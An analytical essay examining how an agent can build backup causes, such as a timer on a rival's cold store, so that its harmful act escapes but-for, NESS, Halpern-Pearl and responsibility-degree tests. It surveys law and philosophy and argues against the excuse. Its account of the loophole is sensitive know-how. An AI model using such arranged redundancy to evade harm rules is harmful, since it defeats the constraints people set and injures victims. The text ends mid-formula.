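# Self-created overdetermination: when an agent arranges for a harm to happen anyway

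## What is self-created overdetermination, and why does it defeat a but-for rule?

Self-created overdetermination occurs when an agent gives a harm more than one sufficient cause. The agent does something harmful, and earlier or at the same moment it also arranges for the harm to happen even without that act. This matters to moral philosophers, theorists of causation and criminal lawyers because many rules against doing harm rest on the idea that an agent is responsible for the difference it makes. An agent with a backup in place can bring about the harm it wanted and then truthfully claim that its final act made no difference.

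In law that idea takes the form of the but-for test. Lawyers ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action, and if not, the action is a but-for cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Courts also read it into statutes. American federal law imposes a twenty-year minimum sentence on a drug dealer when a death "results from" use of the drug, and in *Burrage v. United States*, Scalia (2014), writing for the Supreme Court, took those words to require a but-for cause. The ruling left open what should happen when the dealer's drug would have been enough to kill by itself, which is the kind of case at issue here.

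A harm is overdetermined when it has more than one cause that would have been enough to produce it. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein contrasts this with ordinary joint causation, using two cases that differ only in how hardy the victim is. In both, two assassins, each unaware of the other, shoot the same victim. If one bullet is enough to kill, the death is overdetermined, since the victim would have died even if only one of them had shot. If the victim is unusually hardy and it takes two bullets, each shot is a but-for cause of the death.

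In preemption, a closely related kind of case, one sufficient cause produces the harm and so prevents another from producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two shooters who agree that one of them will kill a dictator. Both take aim, and when the second sees the first fire, he holds back. The first shooter plainly caused the death and the second did not, yet the dictator would have died even if the first had not fired. Philosophers often reserve the word "overdetermination" for cases where both causes operate, while legal theorists also use it for preemption. The wider usage suits this report because an agent can arrange either kind of case.

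A backup cause is something that would have produced the harm if the agent's act had not. A live backup operates at the same time as the act, like the second assassin's bullet. A dormant backup, like the shooter who held back, operates only if the agent does not act.

### The cold store

Suppose that an agent wants a rival's cold store to spoil. At noon it cuts the power by hand. Some time before, it installed a timer that cuts the power at noon if the power is still on. Let A stand for the cut by hand and T for the installing of the timer, B for the timer's cutting the power, and S for the spoiling of the stock. Each letter has the value 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. Two equations describe the arrangement:

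B = T and not A

S = A or B

These are structural equations, a notation in which the item on the left depends on the items on the right and never the reverse. The timer cuts the power if the agent has installed it and has not already made the cut by hand; the stock spoils if either cut happens. Philosophers know the same pair of equations from a stock example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. The difference is that Billy and Suzy are two people, whereas a single agent stands behind both the hand and the timer. T and A can combine in four ways:

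| T: agent installs timer | A: agent cuts power by hand | B: timer cuts power | S: stock spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row shows what happened. To "remove" an act from the model, we set its value directly to 0, leave the other equations unchanged, and recalculate the rest. Removing the manual cut gives the third row, where the timer fires and the stock still spoils. Removing the timer gives the second row, where the manual cut spoils the stock. The stock is saved only in the top row, where both acts are removed.

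So neither act is a but-for cause of the spoilage. A rule that forbids only acts without which the harm would not have occurred therefore does not forbid installing the timer or making the cut at noon, even though the agent did nothing else and the rival lost everything in the store. This happens because the rule uses an act-level test, which removes one act at a time. A plan-level test, which removes all the agent's relevant acts together, gives the verdict most people would expect, though it is disputed whether an agent should answer for its acts as a group.

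The live variant has a second device in place of the timer. This one disables the cooling at noon whatever happens to the power, so that at noon the store loses both. If T now stands for installing that device, the equation is simply S = A or T. The column for S does not change at all, because "A, or else T without A" is logically the same condition as "A or T". Anyone who looks only at whether the harm depends on the act will therefore be unable to tell a live backup from a dormant one. Ordinary judgement does tell them apart: with the timer, the agent's hand spoiled the stock and the timer did nothing, while with the second device both played a part. (David Lewis, whose work of 1973 made counterfactual theories of causation popular, thought that cases with two live causes draw no clear judgement from people. Courts have had no such doubts and treat both as causes.)

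*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines a factor in a formal causal model as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome holds and would fail under some other value of that factor. Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong about the causes it identifies, but says it identifies too few. Lawyers would dispute the first claim, because the test also counts coincidences as causes, but they accept the second. When two culpable people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and each fire would have been enough, courts hold both liable. When one sufficient cause preempts another, courts hold the person behind the preempting cause liable. Judges reach these results by departing from the but-for test, which someone who has to apply a but-for rule to the letter cannot do.

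The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, tries to rescue the test by describing the harm more finely. The question becomes whether the house would have burned down where, when and in the way it did, rather than whether it would have burned down at all. This would work well enough if the agent had set its timer for one o'clock, because the cut by hand would have brought the spoilage forward by an hour, and courts do hold that a cause must accelerate its effect. But the agent set the timer for noon, so the only difference is that a hand on a switch did what a relay would have done. Resting the verdict on that difference in manner creates a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, if effects are described finely enough to dispose of every counterexample, everything seems to become a cause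 of everything else. The entry on counterfactual theories gives the example of a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach, where this approach would count the victim's dinner among the causes of his death.

Two fires that start independently will rarely match in every detail, so a but-for test can still identify a cause if the harm is described finely enough. An agent that builds its own backup can choose how closely the two match, and can therefore remove the differences that the test relies on.

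Another weakness of the but-for test is that it does not specify what to put in place of the act we remove. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant destroys a life preserver, and a sailor drowns for want of it. If she had not destroyed it, it might have been there to throw, or she might have left it alone because she had already pushed the sailor overboard with nobody near enough to help. In an ordinary trial no one would take the second possibility seriously, because the natural replacement for a wrong is its absence, not another wrong by the same person. But when an agent has decided in advance what it will do if its first attempt fails, the correct replacement can be another wrong by that agent.

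### Where backups come from

An agent can create a backup in several ways. It can set up a device, such as the timer. It can rely on its own later act, by resolving to come back and prop the doors open if for any reason it does not cut the power at noon. It can also recruit a person, such as a night watchman whom it pays to pull the plug if the lights are still on. In each case the overdetermination is self-created because the agent made the backup. If the agent instead knows that a storm is about to bring down the power line and cuts the power at noon anyway, it is exploiting a found backup, and the overdetermination is not self-created.

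The but-for test does not capture this distinction. The equations have the same form whether the backup is the timer, the storm, the watchman or the later visit, and in every version removing the cut at noon still leaves the stock spoiled. Removing everything the agent did, however, eliminates the timer, the bribed watchman and the resolve to return, so the stock survives in those versions but still spoils in the storm version.

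People have long used found backups as excuses. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (Stewart, 2012), a study of causation in international criminal law, quotes the arms dealer Viktor Bout, who explained his sales to both sides of the Angolan war by saying, "If I didn't do it, someone else would." Stewart concedes that this is difficult to contradict, given the world market in weapons. Whether such an excuse should ever reduce blame is an old question with serious arguments on each side. That question is separate from whether a person can excuse himself by pointing to a substitute he arranged. Someone could fully accept Bout's excuse and still reject it from a dealer who had first recruited his own replacement.

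Stewart's other example, the firing squad, is harder to classify. Eight soldiers shoot at once, and each can tell himself afterwards that the prisoner would have died even without his shot. Whoever devised the squad built in this redundancy to give the soldiers that comfort, but the soldiers did not devise it. The officer who assembles the squad makes the eight rifles backups to one another, while a conscript who joins the line finds the other seven already there. Whether a backup is made or found therefore depends on whose conduct is in question. It can also be a matter of degree, for example if the agent came upon a storm-damaged power line and loosened it a little further.

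### The excuse of one's own making

Most people respond to the timer by saying that the agent may not benefit from an excuse it has engineered. Criminal lawyers know this principle from contrived defences, where a defendant creates the conditions for a justification or excuse in order to rely on it. *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) gives the example of a provocateur who taunts another person into attacking him so that he may kill in self-defence. Farrell, a philosopher, takes another example from the legal scholars Finkelstein and Katz, in which a man drinks until he is no longer responsible for his actions in order to commit a crime in that state. The Latin name for this problem is *actio libera in causa*, "action free in its cause".

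The principle has two readings, which place the blame on different acts. On the first, people cannot use an excuse they created. Christopher describes this as the criminal law's predominant approach, based on the thought that contrivers have "unclean hands". On the second, the excuse stands, but the agent is answerable for having created it. Christopher says most criminal theorists favour this reading. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks it close to obvious that a person's innocence in the later act has no bearing on their guilt for the earlier one.

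Robinson (1985) makes the fullest case for letting the excuse stand, in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*. In his example, a man starts a forest fire that threatens a town so that he will be justified in burning his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire is coming, everyone has reason to want the farm burned, and denying him the justification would discourage him from saving the town. It would also entitle the farmer to stop him, and a neighbour who helped him burn the same field would be acting lawfully while he was not. Robinson would therefore treat burning the farm as justified but punish the man for starting the forest fire with the intention of burning the farm. Christopher prefers to bar the defence, objecting that Robinson's approach fails to reach people who contrive their own defences across a wide variety of offences. For example, a provocateur's taunt is lawful,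 and so is killing the person he taunted once that person attacks, so it is hard to explain how the two acts add up to a crime.

"It would have spoiled anyway" differs slightly from a plea of that sort. Someone who pleads the firebreak admits burning the farm and offers a justification, whereas the owner of the timer denies that the act at noon caused the loss, and causation is a required element of the offence. Both readings can still be applied to the cold store. Refusing the excuse means judging the cut by hand as though the timer were not there. We then compare the second row of the table with the first, and the cut is a but-for cause of the spoilage. Robinson's worry about discouraging useful conduct does not apply here, because the cut at noon, unlike a firebreak that saves a town, saves nothing.

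Letting the excuse stand works less well, because it shifts attention to installing the timer, and the timer never ran. The forest fire at least led to the burning of the farm. Without the timer, the agent would still have spoiled the stock by hand, so installing it was not a but-for cause of the spoilage. It could be a but-for cause only if the charge were something other than the spoilage, such as an attempt.

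The analysis above assumes that the agent would make the cut at noon with or without the timer. The one exception is an agent that strictly follows a but-for rule and would never have touched the switch without a backup in place. This is also the agent for whom the trick is most useful. In its case A depends on T, so the model needs a third equation, A = T. Without the timer, the agent would not make the cut by hand, and the stock would be safe. Installing the timer is therefore a but-for cause of the spoilage, by way of the agent's own later choice. This result holds only if an agent's later decisions can count as consequences of what it does now.

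## Should the agent be judged act by act or on the whole plan?

On a plan-level test, the agent with the timer is responsible for the spoiled stock whether or not it would have touched the switch without a backup. But if we test the plan by removing everything the agent did, we include irrelevant acts. Suppose the agent also fed its cat that morning. The stock would have survived if the agent had not installed the timer, not cut the power and not fed the cat, yet feeding the cat had nothing to do with the loss. So we look for a set of the agent's own acts where the harm disappears if we remove all of them but remains if we remove only some.

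In the cold store, the smallest set consists of cutting the power and installing the timer. The same procedure gives these results for other arrangements:

| What stands behind the cut at noon | Smallest set of the agent's acts |
|---|---|
| A timer | cutting, installing |
| A watchman whom the agent paid | cutting, paying |
| A timer and a paid watchman | cutting, installing, paying |
| A storm | none |
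| A timer and a storm | none |

The results for the watchman assume that he would not have pulled the plug without being paid. If he hated the rival enough to do it for nothing, the agent found a backup rather than creating one, and the payment made no difference.

An agent cannot escape this test by adding more devices, because each new device joins the set. But a single backup that the agent did not create is enough to defeat the test. If a storm is due to bring the line down at noon, the agent is not responsible under the test, however many timers it built. Courts would still hold it liable, since its act preempted the storm. The plan-level test therefore cannot be a complete account of responsibility for harm, but it can stop an agent from citing its own work as the reason its act made no difference.

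The test can also group acts that don't belong to a plan. Suppose that years ago the agent sold the rival a thermostat in good faith, and that the thermostat was due to fail at noon on the same day. Cutting the power and selling the thermostat then form a smallest set, although the sale wasn't part of a plan. To pick out only plans, the test needs a condition about what the agent knew or intended when setting up the backup.

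### Acts that harm only together

The idea of judging acts in sets comes from Parfit (1984). *Reasons and Persons* calls it a mistake in "moral mathematics" to consider only the effects of single acts. In one of its cases, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him within minutes, and Y kills him before the poison can work. He would still have died if either X or Y had acted differently, so on Parfit's view neither harms him individually. Both still act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

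Parfit saw the problem of the cat. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but that does not make Fred Astaire one of the killers. Parfit therefore held that the people who harm someone together are only the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He also noticed that there may be no single smallest group. The same can happen with one agent's acts. If a cold store needs two of its three cooling units and the agent disables all three, leaving any two alone would have saved the stock, so there are three smallest sets of two acts each. The natural approach is to count an act if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

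A variation on the poisoning case applies to the agent who strictly follows a but-for rule and touches the switch only because the timer is in place. X poisons Parfit as before, but this time Y can save another person's life by doing something that will kill Parfit at once and without pain. Y does it only because Parfit is about to die in agony anyway. Had X not poisoned Parfit, Y would not have killed him, so X alone is the smallest group whose acting differently would have prevented his death. Parfit concludes that Y did what he ought to do. Similarly, the rule-following agent would not have made the cut without the timer, so the smallest set of acts contains only installing the timer, not the cut at noon. It matters a great deal which person is in the set when X and Y are different people, but an agent that does both things is responsible for the loss either way.

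In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took the claim back and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He argued in part that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so a moral theory needs no separate principle about what "we" should do. He compared people who overdetermine a harm to walkers in a flat valley, none of whom can reach higher ground by his own step. This is a serious objection to judging two strangers as a pair, but it has much less force against judging one agent's acts together, because a single agent decides about both the timer and the switch and could have chosen differently on both.

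### Is the timer that never ran part of the harming?

Other philosophers have turned Parfit's suggestion into a theory of harm. They begin from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off if it had not occurred. When two people each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, this account implies that neither shot harms the victim. Neil Feit answers that the two shots together harm the victim, much as pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does.

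*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) sets out Feit's view, which starts from the smallest-set idea. On this idea, several events together harm a person if that person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and the same is not true of any smaller selection of them. Feit adds that any collection of such harms is itself a harm. The addition is meant for cases in which three people shoot and any two of the shots would have killed. Without it, each pair of shots counts as harmful but all three together do not, which Feit thinks is wrong.

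The addition leads to a contradiction. In an example from Carlson and colleagues, a man with a terrible headache takes two pills, which cure it but give him mild heartburn. One pill would have cured him without the heartburn. If he had not taken pill A, he would still have taken pill B and been better off, and the same is true with the pills swapped. Each pill is therefore a harm, and on Feit's view so are the two together. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so the two together are also a benefit. Nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person. Carlson and colleagues find that a quantified version, which Feit prefers, has the same problem, as does a later variant by Magnus Jedenheim Edling.

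The plan-level test doesn't need Feit's addition, so it avoids that objection. Another of their cases targets the core idea. Two people inject a victim with substances that are harmless alone but deadly when mixed. This looks like a very clear example of harming someone together, yet the victim would have lived if either injection had not occurred. Each injection is therefore a smallest set by itself, so the pair does not count as harmful. This is a problem for the idea as an analysis of joint harm, but much less so for a test for holding an agent to account, because if one agent gave both injections, each would meet the ordinary but-for test.

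The most relevant case for the cold store is Carlson and colleagues' Late Shooter. X shoots Z dead. Y then fires into the body, and Y would have killed Z if X had not. The two shots form a smallest set, so every account in this family counts Y's shot among the events that together harmed Z. Carlson and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, since the harm to Z was complete before Y fired. The timer is, if anything, less connected to the harm than Y's shot, since the bullet at least reached the victim while the timer did nothing.

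They conclude that harming someone means affecting that person's well-being for the worse, and that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened cannot capture this. On their view, the cut made by hand spoiled the stock and the timer did not. A supporter of the plan-level test cannot agree and leave the timer out of the plan, because the cut, judged alone, would again make no difference. The test therefore reaches the right verdict on the agent through a doubtful description of the agent's acts. This matters more when there is more than one agent. With two shooters, a false description could lead us to convict Y of a killing he had no part in. With one agent, it attributes the loss to both acts when only one did the damage, but the agent is answerable for either.

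Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that the acts taken together make no difference either. In his example, a journal rejects a manuscript if either of two reviewers advises rejection, and both do. Each would have advised it whatever the other did. So if they had not both advised rejection, one of them still would have, and the author would be no better off. Defenders of plural harm imagine a world in which neither reviewer advises rejection, but Petersson replies that this is not what would have happened. He contrasts such cases with a murder by two accomplices, where it is often reasonable to assume that if they had not both acted, neither would have.

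An agent that builds its own backup may fall on either side of this contrast. If one plan produced both the timer and the cut, there would have been neither without the plan, so the set made a difference in Petersson's sense. But if the agent was so determined to cause the harm that it would have done so by hand alone or by timer alone, his objection applies in full. The plan-level test then compares the agent's conduct with how it ought to have behaved, which was to leave the rival's stock alone, rather than with what it would otherwise have done. Petersson leaves room for such a judgement. He would drop the claim that the set harms anyone, but he allows that an act can be wrong because it belongs to the set, and he suggests that the act is wrong because of the causal tendency it starts. Installing a timer on someone else's power supply starts such a tendency, even if the timer never runs.

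Responsibility for a harm can also depend on a combination of acts rather than on either act alone. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) describes a chemical plant that will explode unless two employees in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Each decides to keep reading a magazine instead. Sartorio argues that neither employee's failure caused the explosion, since pressing one button would have achieved nothing, but that each employee is responsible for the explosion. In her view, the cause was the failure to press both buttons, which occurs if at least one is left unpressed, and each employee shares responsibility for that failure. In another version, a machine controls the second button, which sticks. Sartorio holds that the lone employee is then lucky, and is responsible only for not trying.

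Her argument concerns omissions, and extending it to acts takes a further step. If we take it, the cause of the spoilage is that at least one of the two ways of cutting the power was in place, and the agent is responsible for this because it arranged both. The contrast between the idle colleague and the stuck button also bears on the difference between backups the agent made and backups it found. The stuck button excuses the employee because it was outside his control, so an employee who had jammed the button himself could hardly use the same excuse. Carlson and colleagues note a drawback of this approach, which is that if "at least one of them shot" can be what harms the victim, we no longer need plural harm to explain the case of the two shooters.

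### "I would have done it later anyway"

The sets considered so far contain things the agent actually did, but an agent's backup may be something it would have done. Carlson and colleagues discuss a well-known example, versions of which come from Alastair Norcross and Nathan Hanna, in which a furious man chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him if he had not applied techniques from anger management. The choking left the philosopher better off than he would otherwise have been. The plan-level test does not help, because the dismembering never took place and so cannot be removed.

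The cold store has a version of this with no timer. Let D stand for the agent's returning to prop the doors open, which it would do if it had not cut the power:

D = not A

S = A or D

These are the same equations as for the timer, with the agent's later conduct in place of the device. Setting A to 0 makes D equal to 1, and the stock spoils. If the agent formed a definite resolve to return, we can treat the resolve as an act and remove it. If the agent is merely disposed to return, there is no other act to remove. The stock then survives only if we also hold D at 0, and actualists and possibilists in ethics have long disputed whether we may do so. Actualists hold that what an agent ought to do now depends on what it would go on to do, while possibilists hold that it depends on the best it could go on to do. An actualist therefore lets the equation determine D, while a possibilist sets D to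 0 because the agent is able to keep it there.

The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the book might never get reviewed, which is worse than having the second-best reviewer do it. Only his own delay would prevent him from writing. Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept, while Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, conclude that he ought to decline.

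Critics reply that this excuses people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being lazy. The objection seems stronger in the cold store case. If the agent's return would have ruined the building as well as the stock, actualism implies that the agent ought to cut the power at noon, because it would otherwise do something worse.

Jackson and Pargetter answer that the professor also has another obligation. He ought to accept and write, because he can do both and this is the best course open to him over the whole period. In their view, it does not follow that he ought to accept, because a duty to do two things together need not imply a duty to do each. He therefore fails in a duty even if he declines. The same answer applies to the cold store, where the agent could have kept away from the power at noon and from the doors afterwards, and ought to have done so. The actualist defence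 thus ends in a judgement on the whole course of conduct, which the plan-level test was meant to provide.

This is enough to find fault with the agent afterwards, but it does not forbid the cut at noon. A rule meant to stop the agent has to apply at that moment. Under possibilism it does, because the agent must leave the switch alone whatever it would do later. The drawback is that an agent who follows this advice now and ignores it an hour later may do more damage than one who never followed it. This matters when advising a person with a weak will. But it seems a poor reason to relax a prohibition when the agent itself asks for the exception, since the same prohibition applies to the later act, and an agent that obeyed it both times would do no damage.

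Actualism is sometimes the stricter view. In the earlier case of the agent that touches the switch only because the timer is in place, an actualist can condemn the installation of the timer because the later cut is among its results. A possibilist judges the installation by the best that could have followed, and the agent could still have disarmed the timer and gone home.

Douglas Portmore defends a middle position, securitism, on which the relevant options are those an agent can secure by what it now intends. If the agent could decide at noon not to come back, it cannot offer as an excuse that it would have come back. If no decision made at noon would last until one o'clock, as may be true of someone with an addiction, the agent's later conduct is more like an event outside its control, such as a storm. An agent that arranged its own return as a backup will rarely be in this position, since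 the backup depends on a plan it could drop. Professor Procrastinate, by contrast, puts things off out of weakness, not to give himself an excuse.

Another way around the problem is to compare what an agent did with doing nothing, as the name of Daniel Immerman's "Worse than Nothing Account" of harm suggests. That would make the choking a harm, whatever the man would have done instead. But Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the account faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once, which is how an agent would set up a live backup.

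### Is there any reason not to overdetermine a harm?

Someone who thinks that neither act harms the rival may still hold that the agent had a moral reason to refrain. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, look for the basis of such reasons in a case with many agents. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into a lake, the water rises, and a man on an island drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him. Tom, one of the fifty-one, knows that the man will drown whether or not he adds his load.

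A sceptic says that Tom has no reason to hold back, because he makes nobody worse off. Barry and Øverland call this a powerful position and do not claim to refute it, but they point out a problem. If somebody could still save the islander by imposing a burden on others, it seems permissible to impose a much heavier one on the shovellers than on a bystander. This is hard to explain if none of the shovellers had a duty to refrain.

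Two familiar replies to the sceptic work badly against an agent that made its own backup. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The answer depends on how we describe the act, and nothing terrible follows if everyone shovels waste only when it makes no difference. An agent with a timer can likewise say that it acts only when its act makes no difference. The other reply, from the consequentialist Shelly Kagan, relies on uncertainty. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of twenty-five chickens whenever he has sold twenty-five. A customer seldom knows whether her purchase will trigger the order, and the small chance that it will gives her a reason not to buy. Barry and Øverland object that this gives no reason to someone who knows that the act will make no difference, and an agent that has built and tested its own backup may know this.

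In their own proposal, the strength of the reason depends on how bad the harm is and how probable it is that the agent's act will be among those that actually bring it about. With forty loads needed and fifty-one people shovelling, Tom's probability is 40/51. If one load were enough, it would be 1/51, and his reason would be much weaker. They add that this kind of reason is less stringent than the reason against a harm that would not otherwise occur. Tom may add his load if that is the only way to save someone else from drowning, but not merely to help a friend tidy her garden. If the islander would otherwise have lived, he could not add it even to save the person drowning.

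On this proposal, the reason against cutting the power to the cold store at noon has its full weight, because the agent was certain to be among the actual causes of the spoilage. But if the agent was sure it would make the cut, the timer had no chance of operating, so there was no reason of this kind against installing it. That result is awkward, because a backup its owner is sure never to need has little use except as an excuse. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, offers an account that does provide a reason against installing the timer. On his account, a person has a reason against an act that makes a bad outcome more secure, provided that the outcome might or might not occur. The timer makes the spoilage more secure because the stock would spoil even if the agent tripped on its way to the switch.

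Barry and Øverland's discount for harms that will happen anyway raises a further difficulty when one agent controls all the causes. Suppose the agent sets up fifty devices to cut the power at noon, and is ready to cut it by hand as well. Each of the fifty-one has an equal chance of acting first and spoiling the stock. Each act then has a 1/51 probability of doing the damage, so the reason against it is slight. That may be fair to the fifty-one shovellers, who each controlled only one load. But the probability that one of this agent's acts will spoil the stock is 51 × 1/51, or 1, and adding more devices does not lower it.

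## Which tests of causation and blame can an agent weaken by adding backups?

Adding backups might also weaken other tests of causation and blame, including several that lawyers and computer scientists designed for overdetermined harms. We can check each test on the cold store example by keeping the cut at noon the same, adding backups, and seeing whether the verdict on the cut changes.

The best-known replacement for the but-for test is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set consists of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the cause. The outcome could still have happened without the act, as long as the act was necessary to the set. In the live version of the cold store, the cut at noon was enough by itself, so it forms a sufficient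 set of one and is necessary to that set. The cut was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second device. Installing more devices would not change either result.

With a dormant backup, the result depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives a strict definition for structural equations, on which a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take. If the timer is installed but fails to fire, the cut still guarantees that the stock spoils, but installing the timer does not. So the cut was a cause and the timer was not, which agrees with ordinary judgement. If "sufficient" meant only that the outcome was bound to follow, installing the timer would qualify too, because the stock spoils in both rows of the table where T is 1.

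Suppose the agent installs the timer and then leaves the switch alone. If we let causes work through a chain of intermediate steps, plain NESS counts leaving the switch alone as a cause of the spoilage, because it is a necessary part of what makes the timer fire, and the firing spoils the stock. Beckers calls the parallel result absurd in a case where an assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of the victim's death by another assassin's bullet. The result would also help our agent, which could say that it was going to cause the loss whichever option it chose at noon. To avoid this result, Beckers proposes the Counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS, which also requires that the act had some alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or a part of it. Cutting the power meets this added requirement, but leaving the switch alone does not.

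An act that does only part of the damage can also fail to count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which is enough by itself, so Jane's dose is never a necessary element and only Julie counts as a cause. An agent could copy this by letting a device supply all the heat needed to spoil the stock and propping the door open far enough to let in half that amount. The open door would then not count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn also points out that the verdict on Jane changes if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, although neither woman did anything different. Adding the device would help an agent that owns it very little, because the device is still a cause and the agent installed it.

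### Holding the timer still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but allowed us to ask it in altered circumstances. The three versions of their definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, differ in which alterations they permit. The 2015 version, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, permits the fewest and is the one used below unless another is named. It lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Something is a cause of an outcome on this version if three conditions are met. First, both actually happened. Second, the outcome disappears if we change the supposed cause while holding some set of other facts fixed. Third, no smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

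In the dormant version, the timer did not cut the power, so we may hold B at 0. If we then set A to 0 as well, the equation S = A or B gives 0. The stock survives, so the cut is a cause by itself. With nine timers, we would hold all nine at 0 and get the same answer. Installing the timer is not a cause, because the cut spoils the stock whether or not the timer is installed.

In the live version, by contrast, the second device was running, so we may hold it only at 1, and the stock still spoils without the cut. The cut is therefore not a cause by itself. The stock survives only if we change both the cut and the device, so the pair is a cause and the cut is *part of* a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition allow us to suppose that the device was off, although it was on, and the cut is then a cause by itself.

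Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the newer definition, and he proves that every such part is a cause under both older definitions. So the versions agree about the live backup if "cause" includes parts of causes. But a rule would have to state this explicitly, because a prohibition on acts that are causes by themselves would not cover the live backup.

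Even that wording leaves a gap. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, which Beckers discusses in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and all of them fire at once. Without the leader's decision nobody would have fired, so his act is a cause by itself. Because that single act suffices, no larger group that includes it meets the third condition, and the followers' shots are not even parts of a cause. The cold store has the same structure if the agent touches the switch only because its live backup is in place:

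A = T

S = A or T

Removing the device also removes the cut, so the stock survives, but removing only the cut while the device runs doesn't save it. Halpern's definition therefore counts the installation as a cause, and the cut as neither a cause nor part of one. Under NESS and CNESS the cut is still a cause, because it was enough by itself. By Halpern's definition, the agent is still accountable for the installation, but it would not violate a rule that applied only to the final act. If the timer is dormant, Halpern's definition counts the cut as a cause too, because we can again hold the timer at 0.

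### Dividing responsibility by the number of causes

None of these tests separates a sole cause from one cause among ten. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure that does. They begin with an election. Someone who votes for the winner seems more responsible for the result if the count is 6–5 than if it is 11–0. Their degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that is not a cause, and otherwise

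1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the outcome depend on the act. In the 6–5 vote no change is needed, and each of the six has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

For an agent with k live devices, the equation is S = A or T₁ or ... or Tₖ. The stock spoils without the cut if any device is running, so the cut matters only when all k are off. Turning them off takes k changes, so the agent's degree of responsibility for the cut is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 with one live backup and 1/10 with nine.

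Dormant timers have no such effect. We need only suppose that no timer fired, which is what actually happened, so we change nothing and k is 0. The degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1, however many timers the agent installed.

Chockler and Halpern consider a refinement that would undo this result. They suggest that we might not want to rely on unreasonable suppositions, and that it may be unreasonable to suppose that a perfectly accurate thrower misses. In the cold store, the corresponding supposition is that the power was on at noon and the installed timer failed to fire. If we rule this out, we must instead suppose that the agent never installed the timer. That is one change, so the degree falls to 1/2, and with k timers it falls to 1/(k + 1) again. Chockler and Halpern think the refinement captures a significant intuition. But when the agent made the backup itself, the refinement lets it lower its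 degree by making the backup reliable, because the better it builds the timer, the less reasonable it is to suppose that the timer fails.

The count also depends on how we divide up the agent's conduct. If the agent starts nine live devices with nine separate commands, nine things must change and the cut scores 1/10. If it starts all nine with a single command, only that command must change and the cut scores 1/2. The harm and the motive are the same in both cases. Chockler and Halpern note that the measure can also be used to check how fault-tolerant a system is, since no component of a robust system has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. An agent that wants to be sure of spoiling the stock is also aiming for robustness, so doing the job well lowers the score of each of its acts.

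Some evidence suggests that people share out responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes experiments in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to individuals better than a simple counterfactual model did. Bernstein reports that when a hundred assassins each press a button that would kill the victim, many people feel that the number of assassins lessens each one's responsibility. But both cases involve many people. Bernstein treats the dilution as a form of moral luck, because an assassin has no control over how many others there are or how hardy the victim is. An agent that makes its own backups chooses how many there are, so the number is not a matter of luck. If we represent all its preparations and the cut as a single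 choice, the stock depends directly on that choice and the degree of responsibility is 1.

### How much did the act add?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure something else. Their degree of blameworthiness looks forward from the moment before the act and asks how much more likely the act made the outcome. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, the basic quantity is

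δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

We compute δ for every alternative the agent had and reduce it where the alternative would have cost the agent more than the act did. Blameworthiness is the highest result, which is the largest δ if the costs are equal.

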